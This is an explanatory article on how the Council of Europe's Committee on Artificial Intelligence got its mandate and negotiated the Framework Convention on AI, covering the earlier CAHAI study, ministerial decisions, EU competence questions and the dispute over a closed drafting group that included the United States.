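# The mandate of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the treaty it produced

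## The Council of Europe and the committee that came before

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) was a committee of government representatives at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Between 2022 and 2025 it negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also wrote an accompanying voluntary method for assessing the risks of AI systems. The ministers who set up the committee had asked for "an appropriate legal framework", which did not necessarily mean a treaty. An earlier body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), did much of the groundwork between 2019 and 2021 but had no mandate to negotiate.

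### The organisation, its ministers and its treaties

The Council of Europe dates from 1949, when its founding governments signed its Statute in London. It has 46 member states. It had 47 until it expelled Russia in March 2022, so Russian officials took part in the CAHAI but not in the negotiations that followed. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

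The European Union is a separate organisation, though all 27 of its members also belong to the Council of Europe. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in all its member states. The Council of Europe cannot, and works largely through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, as Jörg Polakiewicz stressed in *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe* (1999). The two bodies also approached AI differently. When the EU proposed its AI regulation in 2021, Jan Kleijssen, a director at the Council of Europe, described the proposal as "very much market orientated" and therefore complementary to his organisation's work, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) of a CAHAI working group.

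The Committee of Ministers makes the Council of Europe's decisions. Its members are the foreign ministers of the member states, who leave most of the business between their sessions to their Deputies. The Committee adopts treaties and sets up the committees that prepare them. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) provides for steering committees, which plan the work in a whole field, and ad hoc committees, which have "a more focused task". Every committee needs terms of reference, defined as "all directives relating to the activities of a committee". These set out its tasks, completion date, membership, working methods and expected cost. They may not outlast the organisation's budget cycle.

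Each member state has one vote in an ad hoc committee, but the committee settles only procedural questions by vote. On other matters, it makes unanimous recommendations or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation with the dissenting opinions attached. These rules replaced a 2011 resolution on 1 January 2022, the day the CAI succeeded the CAHAI.

The Council of Europe's *About Treaties* outlines the stages a treaty goes through. A committee of experts drafts the text, normally with an explanatory report that helps states apply the treaty but does not bind them to one reading of it. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the text, fixing its wording, and opens it for signature by the member states and, where necessary, by other states or organisations that helped to draft it. A government that signs declares its support and its intention to continue the process. The state consents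 to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after its parliament has approved. A state outside the organisation can often join later, if invited, by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratifying. The treaty enters into force once the conditions set out in it are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

No one can force a government through these stages. A member state may vote for a treaty, sign it and never ratify it. The CAHAI counted this among the drawbacks of a treaty when it compared the options.

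### A mandate to study

The work on AI began on 17 May 2019, when ministers meeting in Helsinki instructed their Deputies to examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI. The framework would cover the technology from design to use and be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019) records that the Deputies approved terms of reference for the CAHAI that day, at first only to the end of the year. A later version extended them to 31 December 2021.

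That version, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), repeated the Helsinki wording and specified two products, a feasibility study and a set of potential elements, both based on broad consultation. It did not instruct the committee to draft or negotiate a treaty. The committee's resources were also modest, with two three-day plenary meetings a year, a yearly budget of about €114,000 and one and a half secretariat posts.

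Member governments had votes. The EU and observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, could send representatives without a vote, and so could companies, universities and civil society organisations. Gregor Strojin, an adviser at Slovenia's Supreme Court, chaired the committee, with the Belgian law professor Peggy Valcke as vice-chair. Three working groups, on policy, consultation and legal frameworks, did much of the detailed work.

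### The feasibility study and its options

In December 2020, at an online plenary of more than 200 people, the committee adopted the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020). The study found that existing human rights law applied to AI but had gaps. Rights were so broadly worded that judges and developers might not know what those rights required of an AI system. No treaty expressly guaranteed human oversight, technical robustness or explainability. People could go to court over a violated right, but the law offered much less protection against damage to elections or to the legal system as a whole.

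The committee cited Convention 108+, the organisation's modernised data protection treaty, as an example of how narrow the existing protection could be. The treaty gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers only the processing of personal data, and a cursory check by an official could be enough to make it inapplicable, because the decision would no longer be purely automated.

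States could try to close the gaps by amending existing treaties. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have had the most authority, but it suited broad rights better than detailed duties for developers, would have bound only the states that ratified it, and would have sent more cases to an overloaded court. Updating Convention 108+ on data protection or the Budapest Convention on cybercrime would have made use of existing networks for monitoring and enforcement. But each covers only part of the field, and states had finished revising the data protection treaty only in 2018.

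A new treaty could cover all of it, either as a convention or as a framework convention. Both have the same legal force, but a convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, whereas a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable discretion in carrying them out. Someone harmed by an AI system could not normally rely in court on a framework convention that their country had ratified, because the national legislature would first have to turn its principles into rights.

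The committee thought concrete common rules would give legal certainty and protect people better. But it also saw a risk that governments would refuse to join an overly prescriptive treaty, or would join it and find that rigid rules held back useful research. Starting with a framework convention and adding detailed protocols later would avoid both problems, although each protocol would need its own ratifications and several layers of rules might make compliance harder.

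The remaining option was non-binding texts, such as recommendations, declarations and manuals, along with shared good practice and a common model for assessing impacts. Such texts are quick to adopt and easy to revise. But the committee considered voluntary codes insufficient on their own because they lacked effective enforcement, and no substitute for the duties that states already have under the European Convention on Human Rights.

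It concluded that a binding instrument with general principles for all sectors should be combined with binding or non-binding texts for particular sectors. It left open whether the general instrument should be a convention or a framework convention.

### What the ministers decided in Hamburg

The ministers took up the study at their 131st session, in Hamburg and by videoconference, on 21 May 2021. They quoted their decision two months later in a reply to the Parliamentary Assembly, the organisation's body of national parliamentarians, which had called for a binding instrument the previous autumn. According to that reply, the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), the ministers did the following:

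- They gave priority to work on "an appropriate legal framework" for AI that would also be conducive to innovation.
- They invited their Deputies, "while examining the full range of possible options", to focus particularly on a framework that could combine "a binding legal instrument of a transversal character" with further binding or non-binding instruments for specific sectors. "Transversal" here means applying across all sectors.
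- They aimed to have negotiations on the transversal instrument under way by their next session, in May 2022.

The CAI's terms of reference refer back to this decision, which did not commit the ministers to a binding treaty. They called the framework "possible", wrote that it "can" include a binding instrument, and kept the other options open. Strojin read the decision the same way, telling the legal working group ten days later that the organisation "may engage" in drawing up such a text. Still, the transversal instrument was the only one for which the ministers named a starting date, and they described it only as binding.

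The CAHAI was still not a negotiating body after Hamburg. At the same working group meeting, the secretariat presented model provisions that looked much like a draft treaty. Claudia Luciani, another director, called them a "mock-up" to help delegates decide what a future instrument should cover, and she and Kleijssen both reminded the group that it was not yet negotiating. The secretariat added that the work was still at the level of experts, not member states. Delegates could therefore explore an idea without committing their governments to it, and governments that had raised no objection in 2021 could still do so in 2022.

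The committee ran its public consultation from 31 March to 9 May 2021. The questionnaire drew 260 replies: 80 from civil society, 73 from public bodies, 53 from academia, 50 from the private sector and 4 from the internet's technical community. Of these, 234 came from organisations based in Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The replies therefore reflected interested European opinion fairly but were a poor guide to what anyone elsewhere would accept. This was a weakness because the committee hoped countries on other continents would join the treaty.

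Governments disagreed on several points when the plenary met in July. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records that some delegations wanted to leave out "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, because those uses are hard to separate. Others wanted to include the civilian uses so that no one could escape the rules by citing a military use. Delegations also split over whether liability for damage was a matter for domestic law, and no clear majority emerged on how to treat AI research.

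### The "Possible elements"

The CAHAI held its last plenary from 30 November to 2 December 2021 and unanimously adopted its closing document, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The document went to the Deputies for their meeting the following February. The committee was now firmer than the ministers had been in Hamburg, concluding that an appropriate legal framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument". It again did not choose between a convention and a framework convention, but it tended to favour giving individuals some direct rights alongside the duties on states. Under its definitions from a year earlier, that pointed towards an ordinary convention.

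The instrument was to cover both public and private actors. All AI systems would have to meet basic requirements such as transparency, and riskier systems would have to meet stricter ones. The proposed principles included human dignity, equal treatment, gender equality, protection of vulnerable groups, sound data governance, explainability, accountability and human oversight.

Where someone uses an AI system to make or inform decisions affecting people's legal rights or other significant interests, the committee wanted at least these safeguards:

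- a right to an effective remedy before a national authority;
- a right to know that an AI system is involved in the decision;
- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and to choose a human in addition or instead.

Public authorities would also have to provide human review and explain the system's role. States could limit the individual safeguards by law where "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society", and the right to human review would not apply where there were "competing legitimate overriding grounds". The committee also proposed protection for whistle-blowers, independent national supervisors and a committee of the parties to support the treaty's implementation.

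The committee was cautious about prohibitions. It said the treaty should make it possible to ban or suspend AI applications that pose an unacceptable risk, but only after an objective finding of such a risk and only if no equally effective measure is available. There should also be a procedure for lifting the ban later. The committee asked for "particular attention" to social scoring that decides access to essential services, and to biometric systems that identify people or infer their emotions, especially where they lead to mass surveillance. It did not propose to ban them. Some delegations had argued in the legal working group in May that social scoring might have benefits.

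Beyond this core, the committee wanted a non-binding model, known as HUDERIA, for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A full assessment would be required only where an initial review had found clear signs of risk. The committee also suggested an additional instrument for the public sector, and left health care, education, social benefits, political micro-targeting and deepfakes to possible sectoral texts. Russia stated for the record that the need for another public-sector instrument was "not evident".

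The committee also recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could join. It pointed to the Budapest Convention, which had 66 parties at the time, and the original data protection convention, which had 55. Many of these parties were not members of the Council of Europe.

The treaty would not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute places it outside the organisation's remit. The committee left it to whoever would develop the framework to decide whether the treaty could cover national security and dual-use systems. On civil liability, it proposed only a closer look at whether states needed a common approach.

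### The objection from civil society

*The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI* quotes the response of several organisations that had sat in the CAHAI as observers, which said its recommendations "fall far short of what is needed". Francesca Fanucci of ECNL found it "particularly worrisome" that states could decide whether to include dual-use AI. As the CAI opened its negotiations in spring 2022, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and five other organisations repeated the criticism in their *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*. They asked the negotiators to make the treaty unambiguously cover national security and the civilian side of dual-use systems, and to have it reinforce existing human rights law instead of replacing it.

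The CAHAI had little choice about excluding defence, given the Statute. Its critics had the stronger argument on national security, because the secretariat had told the legal working group in May 2021 that surveillance and the work of security services did not necessarily fall outside the organisation's remit. The committee could have recommended covering them, but its members were divided and it did not.

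The organisations' remaining demand was that civil society keep a meaningful role in the process. They had some reason to press it, because the CAHAI had decided at its final plenary to give its working groups' material to the CAI and withhold it from the public (Council of Europe, *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions*, 2021).

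## What the mandate said and how it came to mean a binding treaty

The Deputies approved the CAI's mandate at their budget meeting of 23 to 25 November 2021, before the CAHAI had finished its work. The final text, dated 24 November, is part of the Council of Europe's *Programme and Budget 2022-2025* (2021), which sets out the terms of reference of nearly forty committees. The CAHAI's last plenary opened on 30 November, and the Deputies did not take up its "Possible elements" until 16 February 2022. The CAHAI's conclusion that the instrument should be binding therefore came too late for the mandate, which follows the more cautious wording of the Hamburg decision.

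### Three years, one deliverable

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) set the committee's term from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024. The Deputies approved the first two years outright but 2024 only provisionally, because they had not yet adopted a budget for that year.

The committee had eight tasks, including consulting widely, co-ordinating with other committees and advising the ministers on future priorities. It had only one deliverable, an "appropriate legal instrument" on AI, due by 15 November 2023. The Steering Committee for Human Rights, whose terms of reference are in the same volume, had twenty-one.

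Only the Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty, so the November date could only be a deadline for a draft. The European Commission read it that way in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022), in which it asked EU governments for permission to negotiate. It said the CAI would draft the text by November 2023 and finalise it before closing in 2024.

The Deputies planned three plenary meetings in 2022 and four in 2023, each lasting three days. They set aside €135,800 for the 2022 plenaries and €178,400 for those in 2023, to cover travel, interpretation, translation and printing. The Council of Europe had originally allowed €181,100 for 2023, but reduced it after Russia's expulsion because it had one fewer delegate's travel to pay for. Smaller sums were for working groups and the Bureau, the nine members who prepared the committee's meetings.

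The secretariat had one and a half posts, no more than the CAHAI had to write a study, while the Steering Committee for Human Rights had five and a half.

### What "appropriate" left open

The CAI's central task was to "establish an international negotiation process" and draw up "an appropriate legal framework" for AI. This framework "can be composed of" a binding transversal instrument containing general common principles, plus binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors. By writing "can", the Deputies permitted a treaty without requiring one. In the deliverable, they narrowed the framework to one instrument, but still called it "appropriate" and did not specify whether it had to be binding.

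The Deputies used "legal instrument" to cover more than treaties, though the term may suggest a treaty to a lawyer or diplomat. Elsewhere in the same volume, they asked the Steering Committee for Human Rights for a "draft non-binding legal instrument" on protecting rights in a crisis and a draft recommendation on human rights and the environment. They named the form when they had already chosen one. They had not chosen one for AI, so the CAI could have fulfilled its mandate as written by producing a recommendation.

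Governments seemed to expect a treaty, though they had not yet agreed to one. An international negotiation is a more elaborate process than a recommendation needs, and in Hamburg the ministers had set a starting date only for talks on the transversal instrument.

The Deputies had also left themselves able to decide the form of the instrument later without changing the terms of reference. The CAI was to carry out its central task, and produce its deliverable, "in accordance with the relevant decisions of the Committee of Ministers".

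The mandate set no deadline for the sectoral instruments. Other committees were already working on AI in their own fields, so the CAI could concentrate on the general text. It was also supposed to guide those committees and help them resolve problems. A Council of Europe brochure from 2023 lists some of their work: a handbook on AI and human rights, a report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, guidelines for journalists who use AI, and a study of discrimination. In the brochure's foreword, Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić described such sectoral work as a complement to the binding instrument.

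### What "conducive to innovation" added

The instrument had to follow the organisation's standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but it also had to be "conducive to innovation". The ministers had not mentioned innovation in Helsinki in 2019. They added it in Hamburg, a month after the European Commission proposed its AI regulation, and the Deputies copied it into both the central task and the deliverable without defining it.

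Bjørn Berge, the Deputy Secretary General, offered an interpretation of the mandate when the CAI first met, on 4 April 2022. He said in *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible". He thought the instrument should neither over-regulate nor stifle innovation, and he believed this was what member states wanted. He said the committee should take a "prudent, fact-based approach" and focus on general common principles, with specific norms where the mandate allowed them.

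In the same speech, Berge, the Deputy Secretary General, still called national initiatives, ethical standards and non-binding guidance "simply not enough" in a competitive market that crosses borders. He wanted a level playing field for those who develop AI and those who use it. On this view, the rules should be general to protect innovation and binding to keep competition fair. A framework convention, which is roughly a treaty of broad principles, would meet both aims.

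The phrase gave negotiators no test for deciding whether a particular rule went too far. Governments could cite the phrase to oppose detailed obligations or to support clear rules that they thought would encourage investment. Its most concrete effect on the first draft was a clause requiring states to provide a supervised environment in which developers could test AI systems.

### The recommendation in Rome

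The committee's deadline was clear, but Berge said "we need a decision on" whether the result would be a convention. The ministers were to decide in Turin on 20 May, and Berge hoped they would choose a convention. In *High Level Segment*, another speech from the same day, Berge hoped more specifically for "a new framework convention" that would set standards "just like the Budapest Convention". The Budapest Convention, which covers cybercrime, is an ordinary convention with detailed obligations, so the comparison was more about international reach than legal form.

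The CAI met in Rome from 4 to 6 April, with some delegates online. It elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and vice-director of Switzerland's communications office, as Chair. Strojin, who had chaired the CAHAI, became Vice-Chair. He presented the CAHAI's results, and the delegates then discussed the secretariat's outline of the future instrument.

According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from the meeting, the CAI then agreed unanimously to recommend to the ministers that the "appropriate legal instrument" in its mandate should be "a legally binding instrument, open also to interested non-member States", because this would produce the most efficient and comprehensive framework.

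This went further than the CAHAI's similar conclusion because the CAI's members represented governments that were about to negotiate, whereas the CAHAI's delegates had been working as experts. None of the CAI's members objected to a binding text. Cyprus and Iceland had sent no one, and Russia had left the organisation less than three weeks earlier.

The recommendation was only advice, since the committee could not decide the scope of its own mandate. Its members seem to have been careful about this. They asked Schneider, the new Chair, to prepare a draft well before the next plenary and to take account of whatever the ministers decided in Turin, and they did not use the word "convention" in their recommendation. The Italian Presidency of the Committee of Ministers was equally careful on the last day of the meeting, describing the CAI's goal as a "common legal instrument" in the Council of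 Europe's *Global solutions to artificial intelligence challenges* (2022).

### The ministers' answer in Turin

At their meeting in Turin on 20 May 2022, foreign ministers welcomed the CAI's unanimous recommendation for "a transversal legally binding instrument" and instructed their Deputies to "speedily proceed with the elaboration of the appropriate instrument". The Council of Europe reproduced this decision in its 2023 brochure.

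The CAI had recommended a binding instrument that was conducive to innovation and open to non-members. In their account of the recommendation, the ministers also described the instrument as "transversal" and "focused on general common principles", phrases from the terms of reference. These additions made a detailed treaty less likely, since an instrument that covers every sector and concentrates on general principles has little room for precise rules.

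They added that the Deputies should take account of other international legal frameworks, including those "under development". The obvious example was the EU's AI regulation, which was still under negotiation. Three months later, the European Commission pointed out that the regulation overlapped heavily with the planned treaty.

A Council of Europe press release issued that day reported that the ministers had asked for work on a legally binding instrument. That is a fair summary, but the decision was slightly looser. The ministers "welcomed" the idea of a binding text, but their instruction again used the word "appropriate".

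Four days later, Jan Kleijssen told the CAI's Bureau that the Committee of Ministers was still discussing "the nature of this instrument", according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) of the meeting. The secretariat added that, because of Turin, it could not send a draft to delegations until the end of June. The Bureau approved an outline of the instrument to send to the ministers for information, and a plan for the six plenaries left for negotiation.

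### The instruction of 30 June

The Deputies decided on a binding treaty on 30 June 2022, at their 1438th meeting. In the decision, which the European Commission's memorandum quotes, they told the CAI to move quickly in drawing up "a legally binding instrument of a transversal nature", with "convention" or "framework convention" in brackets as possible names. The other conditions from Turin still applied. The instrument had to focus on general common principles, be conducive to innovation, be open to non-member states and take account of other legal frameworks.

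Unlike the Turin version, the new instruction went directly to the CAI and did not include the word "appropriate". Both of the permitted names refer to treaties, so a recommendation would no longer satisfy the instruction. The new instruction came almost exactly six months after the committee's mandate began.

The Deputies did not rewrite the terms of reference to match the June instruction. When officials later updated the document to reflect Russia's departure, they corrected the number of delegates and the budget but kept "can be composed of" and "appropriate legal instrument". Keeping the old wording made little practical difference because, under the organisation's rules, any directive about a committee's work counts as part of its terms of reference, and the June instruction was plainly such a directive.

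According to the Council of Europe brochure, the ministers took a single step, establishing the CAI and "tasking it with elaborating a [Framework] Convention". That is accurate for the period after 30 June 2022. For the first six months, the committee was allowed and strongly expected to work towards a treaty, but had not been instructed to. If governments had changed their minds in Turin, they could have asked the CAI for a recommendation without changing its terms of reference.

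### Convention or framework convention

The remaining choice was how much detail to settle in the treaty itself. Either form would be binding, but the CAHAI had explained that a framework convention would leave more of the detail to national law.

If an AI system rejects someone's application for a benefit, an ordinary convention could give that person a right to have a human official review the decision, defined precisely enough for a court to apply. A framework convention would more likely oblige the state to make sure that some form of review exists, and leave national law to determine who could ask for it, on what grounds and by when. The result might be just as good for the applicant, but it would depend much more on the national legislature.

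The first full draft has features of both a framework convention and an ordinary one. Schneider's text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), is dated 30 June 2022, the day of the Deputies' instruction. It requires states to provide a right to human review of important decisions, but leaves the exercise of that right to domestic law, as one would expect in a framework convention. It also lists practices that states must ban, including public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people, which is the kind of specific obligation the CAHAI associated with an ordinary convention.

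The draft is the clearest guide to what "framework" was meant to add. According to its preamble, further binding or non-binding instruments for specific sectors may follow the treaty "in view of its framework character". This matches the terms of reference, with general principles at the centre and sectoral texts around them. States could create the same structure under a treaty called simply a convention, because they can add protocols to either kind. The name therefore signalled an intention more than it created a legal difference, and a state's obligations depend on the wording of each article.

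Drafters normally put square brackets around words that the parties have not agreed on. "[Framework]" is most likely bracketed in the title because the Deputies had offered both names without choosing one. Schneider seems to have leaned towards a framework convention, since the reference to "framework character" in the preamble has no brackets.

The word "framework" stayed in brackets for at least six months. At its second plenary in September 2022, the CAI set up a group to prepare the "draft [framework] convention", according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). The organisation's brochure still used the bracketed title in 2023.

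At a summit in Reykjavík in May 2023, heads of state and government promised to finalise the "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence" as a priority, in a declaration quoted in the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. The CAI published a working draft under that name in July. The choice of a framework convention was unsurprising, since every step since Hamburg had favoured general principles, but it went against the CAHAI's preference for giving individuals some direct rights.

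### More time

The negotiations took longer than the Deputies had planned. The CAI held two plenaries in 2022 instead of three, after the meeting planned for November was replaced by one in January 2023. The original schedule listed only one two-day plenary for 2024, as the work was expected to be nearly over by then.

The Deputies replaced that provisional year with a mandate that ran from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025, set out in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). The main deliverable was now a "Draft Framework Convention", due on 30 April 2024, five and a half months after the original deadline. The treaty was to cover the "design, development, use, and decommissioning" of AI systems, whereas the old mandate had referred to "development, design, and application". The Deputies also wanted the treaty to be based on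 other relevant international standards as well as the Council of Europe's own.

The new mandate also required the committee to complete HUDERIA, its risk assessment method, as a separate non-binding text by the end of 2024, and to hold an event promoting the convention by the end of 2025. The Deputies paid for four three-day plenaries in 2024, at €180,500, and two shorter ones in 2025, at €95,500. The secretariat still had one and a half posts.

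The description of the committee's tasks was still ambiguous. The committee was to "finalise" a legal framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument, although the deliverable listed a few lines below was a named treaty with a due date. The CAI completed the text on 15 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*. That was four months after the first deadline and six weeks before the second.

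## Who could negotiate, and the part played by the United States

The CAI had recommended in Rome that non-member states be able to join the treaty, and the ministers agreed. But under the committee's terms of reference, those states could attend and speak but not vote. In September 2022 the CAI created a drafting group that included both member and non-member states but excluded civil society, companies and the Council of Europe's own bodies. A business federation that attended the committee reported that the United States had proposed this arrangement and that the committee had never formally agreed to it.

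### Members, participants and observers

In the terms of reference, the Council of Europe sorted those who could attend into three classes:

- **Members** were the governments of the member states. Each could send several representatives but had only one vote.
- **Participants** had no vote. They included the EU, five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), international bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and the organisation's own institutions, among them the Parliamentary Assembly and the European Court of Human Rights. The Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, was also a participant.
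- **Observers** had no vote either. They were Israel, the European network of national human rights institutions, the Global Partnership on AI, the internet companies with which the organisation has a partnership, and 21 named campaign, professional, business and research bodies that had observed the CAHAI.

The labels are confusing because an "observer state" of the Council of Europe, such as the United States, was a "participant" in the CAI, not an "observer". Israel does not have that status at the Council, so it was an observer in the CAI, as were Microsoft and Human Rights Watch. The distinction made little practical difference to the two countries, since both could speak, neither could vote and both paid their own expenses.

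Russia would have been a voting member, but its membership of the Council of Europe ended on 16 March 2022, 19 days before the CAI first met. It did not appear in either of the other classes.

### The states from outside

The Council of Europe names eleven non-member states that took part in drafting and negotiating the convention. Six were in the original terms of reference: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana also joined the committee, but the organisation does not count them among the negotiators, presumably because they arrived after the text was finished.

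Some of the eleven were much more involved than others. The Council of Europe's attendance list for September 2022 has eight Americans, from the State, Justice and Defense departments, which was more than any member state sent. Canada and Japan sent seven delegates each. Mexico sent one, as did Germany, and the Holy See sent none.

Though large, the group also left out much of the world. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists five negotiating countries from the "Global Majority", its term for marginalised countries outside the West. All five are in Latin America. Neither China nor any African government helped write the treaty.

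The non-European delegations that spoke in September wanted to discuss the overall direction before going through the draft in detail. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, they asked the committee to approach the convention as a potentially global instrument and not only from a European point of view.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with people involved, reports that US officials wanted the first binding AI treaty to suit American interests. They also wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI. One interviewee saw the treaty as a possible tool in the rivalry with China. Congress was still debating its own approach, so US negotiators had no comprehensive national law to work from, and they preferred general principles. Hoxtell concludes that the United States and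 the European Commission dominated the talks.

### The EU's own mandate

The EU did not yet have a negotiating mandate at the September 2022 meeting. Its delegation said that, until it had one, neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the draft. They could only ask questions. The member states affected made up 27 of the CAI's 46 voting members.

The Commission had already written to EU governments in August telling them not to engage further, according to a report by the news site Euractiv quoted in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The announcement still surprised observers. The human rights group Global Partners Digital argued in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that a delay would hurt people in countries outside the EU, whom the EU's AI regulation would mostly not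 protect. Eight organisations protested jointly, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*.

The CAI postponed its November plenary to January partly because of the EU's difficulty, though delegations also mentioned clashes with other events and the need to co-ordinate their positions at home.

Only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or change their scope. This one might do so because it overlapped with the proposed AI regulation, so the EU needed a mandate. On 21 November, two days before the plenary was originally due to start, the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, authorised the Commission to negotiate. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) limits that authority to "matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union".

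EU governments kept their places in the CAI and could decide whether to sign or ratify. But they had to support the Union's negotiator, and on matters of shared competence they had to work closely with the Commission so that the EU presented a united position. The decision also states that national security remains each country's sole responsibility. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which the Czech Presidency sent to governments in October, contained two versions, only one of which included that sentence. The other would have had the EU try to keep national security out of the treaty.

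The Commission called the limit on its authority "legally incorrect" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). It argued that the whole convention might fall within exclusive EU competence, which would have left the member states with nothing to negotiate themselves. The governments adopted their narrower wording anyway, without settling exactly where exclusive EU competence ended.

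By February 2023 the Commission was representing the Union in the talks. Because the EU countries largely negotiated through it, the United States had fewer separate European positions to deal with.

### A seat for "potential Parties"

At the September meeting, the CAI also set up a group to draft the treaty. The group was "composed of potential Parties" and would report to the plenary.

The terms of reference do not include the category "potential Party". They set aside €20,000 a year for working groups but do not mention a drafting group. The CAI did not define "potential Party" either, but it is clear enough that the term meant a state, or the EU, that could join the treaty, whether or not it had promised to sign.

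The new test cut across the three existing classes:

| | Class in the mandate | Vote in the CAI | Seat in the drafting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 member states | Member | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Participant | No | Yes |
| United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Holy See | Participant | No | Yes |
| Israel | Observer | No | Yes |
| Parliamentary Assembly, Conference of INGOs and other Council of Europe bodies | Participant | No | No |
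| OECD, UNESCO and other international organisations | Participant | No | No |
| Companies, civil society and research bodies | Observer | No | No |

The mandate gave the United States the same standing as the Parliamentary Assembly, and Israel the same standing as AlgorithmWatch. Of these four, only the United States and Israel could now help write the text.

The Americans still had no vote, and the plenary still had to approve whatever the group produced. But negotiators seeking agreement rarely need to vote, and a clause is easier to shape during drafting than to reopen afterwards in a larger meeting.

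### The disputed decision

The official list of the CAI's decisions, dated 23 September, includes the establishment of the group without mentioning any disagreement. The longer meeting report records that some delegations wanted a smaller drafting group and that others preferred several working groups in parallel, an idea that met some scepticism. It does not name the delegations.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation with observer status, did name the countries behind the proposal after the following meeting. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), which carries the wrong year, says that the United States made the proposal and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. The ICC wrote that there was "no formal approval of the motion through consensus", but that the minutes presented it as approved.

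Euractiv reported on 17 January 2023, in passages quoted by Statewatch, that the United States had asked for a closed group "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the Americans had pressed the secretariat, and that the secretariat recorded the proposal as a decision because the Council of Europe wanted a US signature.

The dates give some support to the official version. The list of decisions is dated the last day of the meeting, and the final item on that day's agenda was to adopt it. If delegates had the finished text in front of them, they approved the drafting group along with the rest of the list. In early November the committee's Bureau was already referring to the group "as agreed by the Committee", according to the Council of Europe's report of the Bureau's meeting.

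However, the ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), its summary of the September session, does not mention a drafting group. A short summary might leave out a procedural point, but the ICC would have had good reason to include this one if it had just lost its place in the drafting.

The accounts can be reconciled if the United States made the proposal, two governments supported it, and the Chair and secretariat treated the lack of objections as consent. Committees often work like this, and observers could easily have left without realising that anything had been settled. The claim that the United States made the proposal is fairly well supported, since the ICC had a delegate at the September meeting and no obvious reason to invent it. Only anonymous sources support the claim of pressure on the secretariat.

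### The challenge in January

Six organisations wrote to the Chair, Thomas Schneider, to complain that the CAI had excluded them from the drafting: AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe. Their letter reached the Bureau on the evening of 4 January 2023. According to the Council of Europe's report, the Bureau met the next day and advised against changing the decision to exclude them, but wanted the Chair to explain more fully how the plenary would be involved.

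The organisations repeated their request at the plenary a week later, and the Conference of INGOs pointed to its special status with the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's report, four member states' delegations supported closer observation of the drafting. The ICC identified Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic, and thought for a time that the committee might reverse its decision. Then the United Kingdom and the EU suggested keeping the decision, and the other countries agreed.

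According to the Council of Europe's list of decisions from this meeting, the committee decided "not to revise" its earlier decision. After that, the argument about September mattered much less in practice. Responsibility also shifted, because Schneider had put the question to the members with a right to vote, which the United States did not have. Whatever the Americans had done in September, European governments chose in January to keep the group closed.

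In October, EU governments had discussed draft negotiating instructions that called for "meaningful participation for all relevant stakeholders", including civil society, companies and universities. But three months later, the EU's representatives spoke against letting those groups observe the negotiations.

### The case for closing the drafting

The argument for a closed group was that states make treaties, that they negotiate more frankly in private, and that an American signature was worth excluding others from the negotiations.

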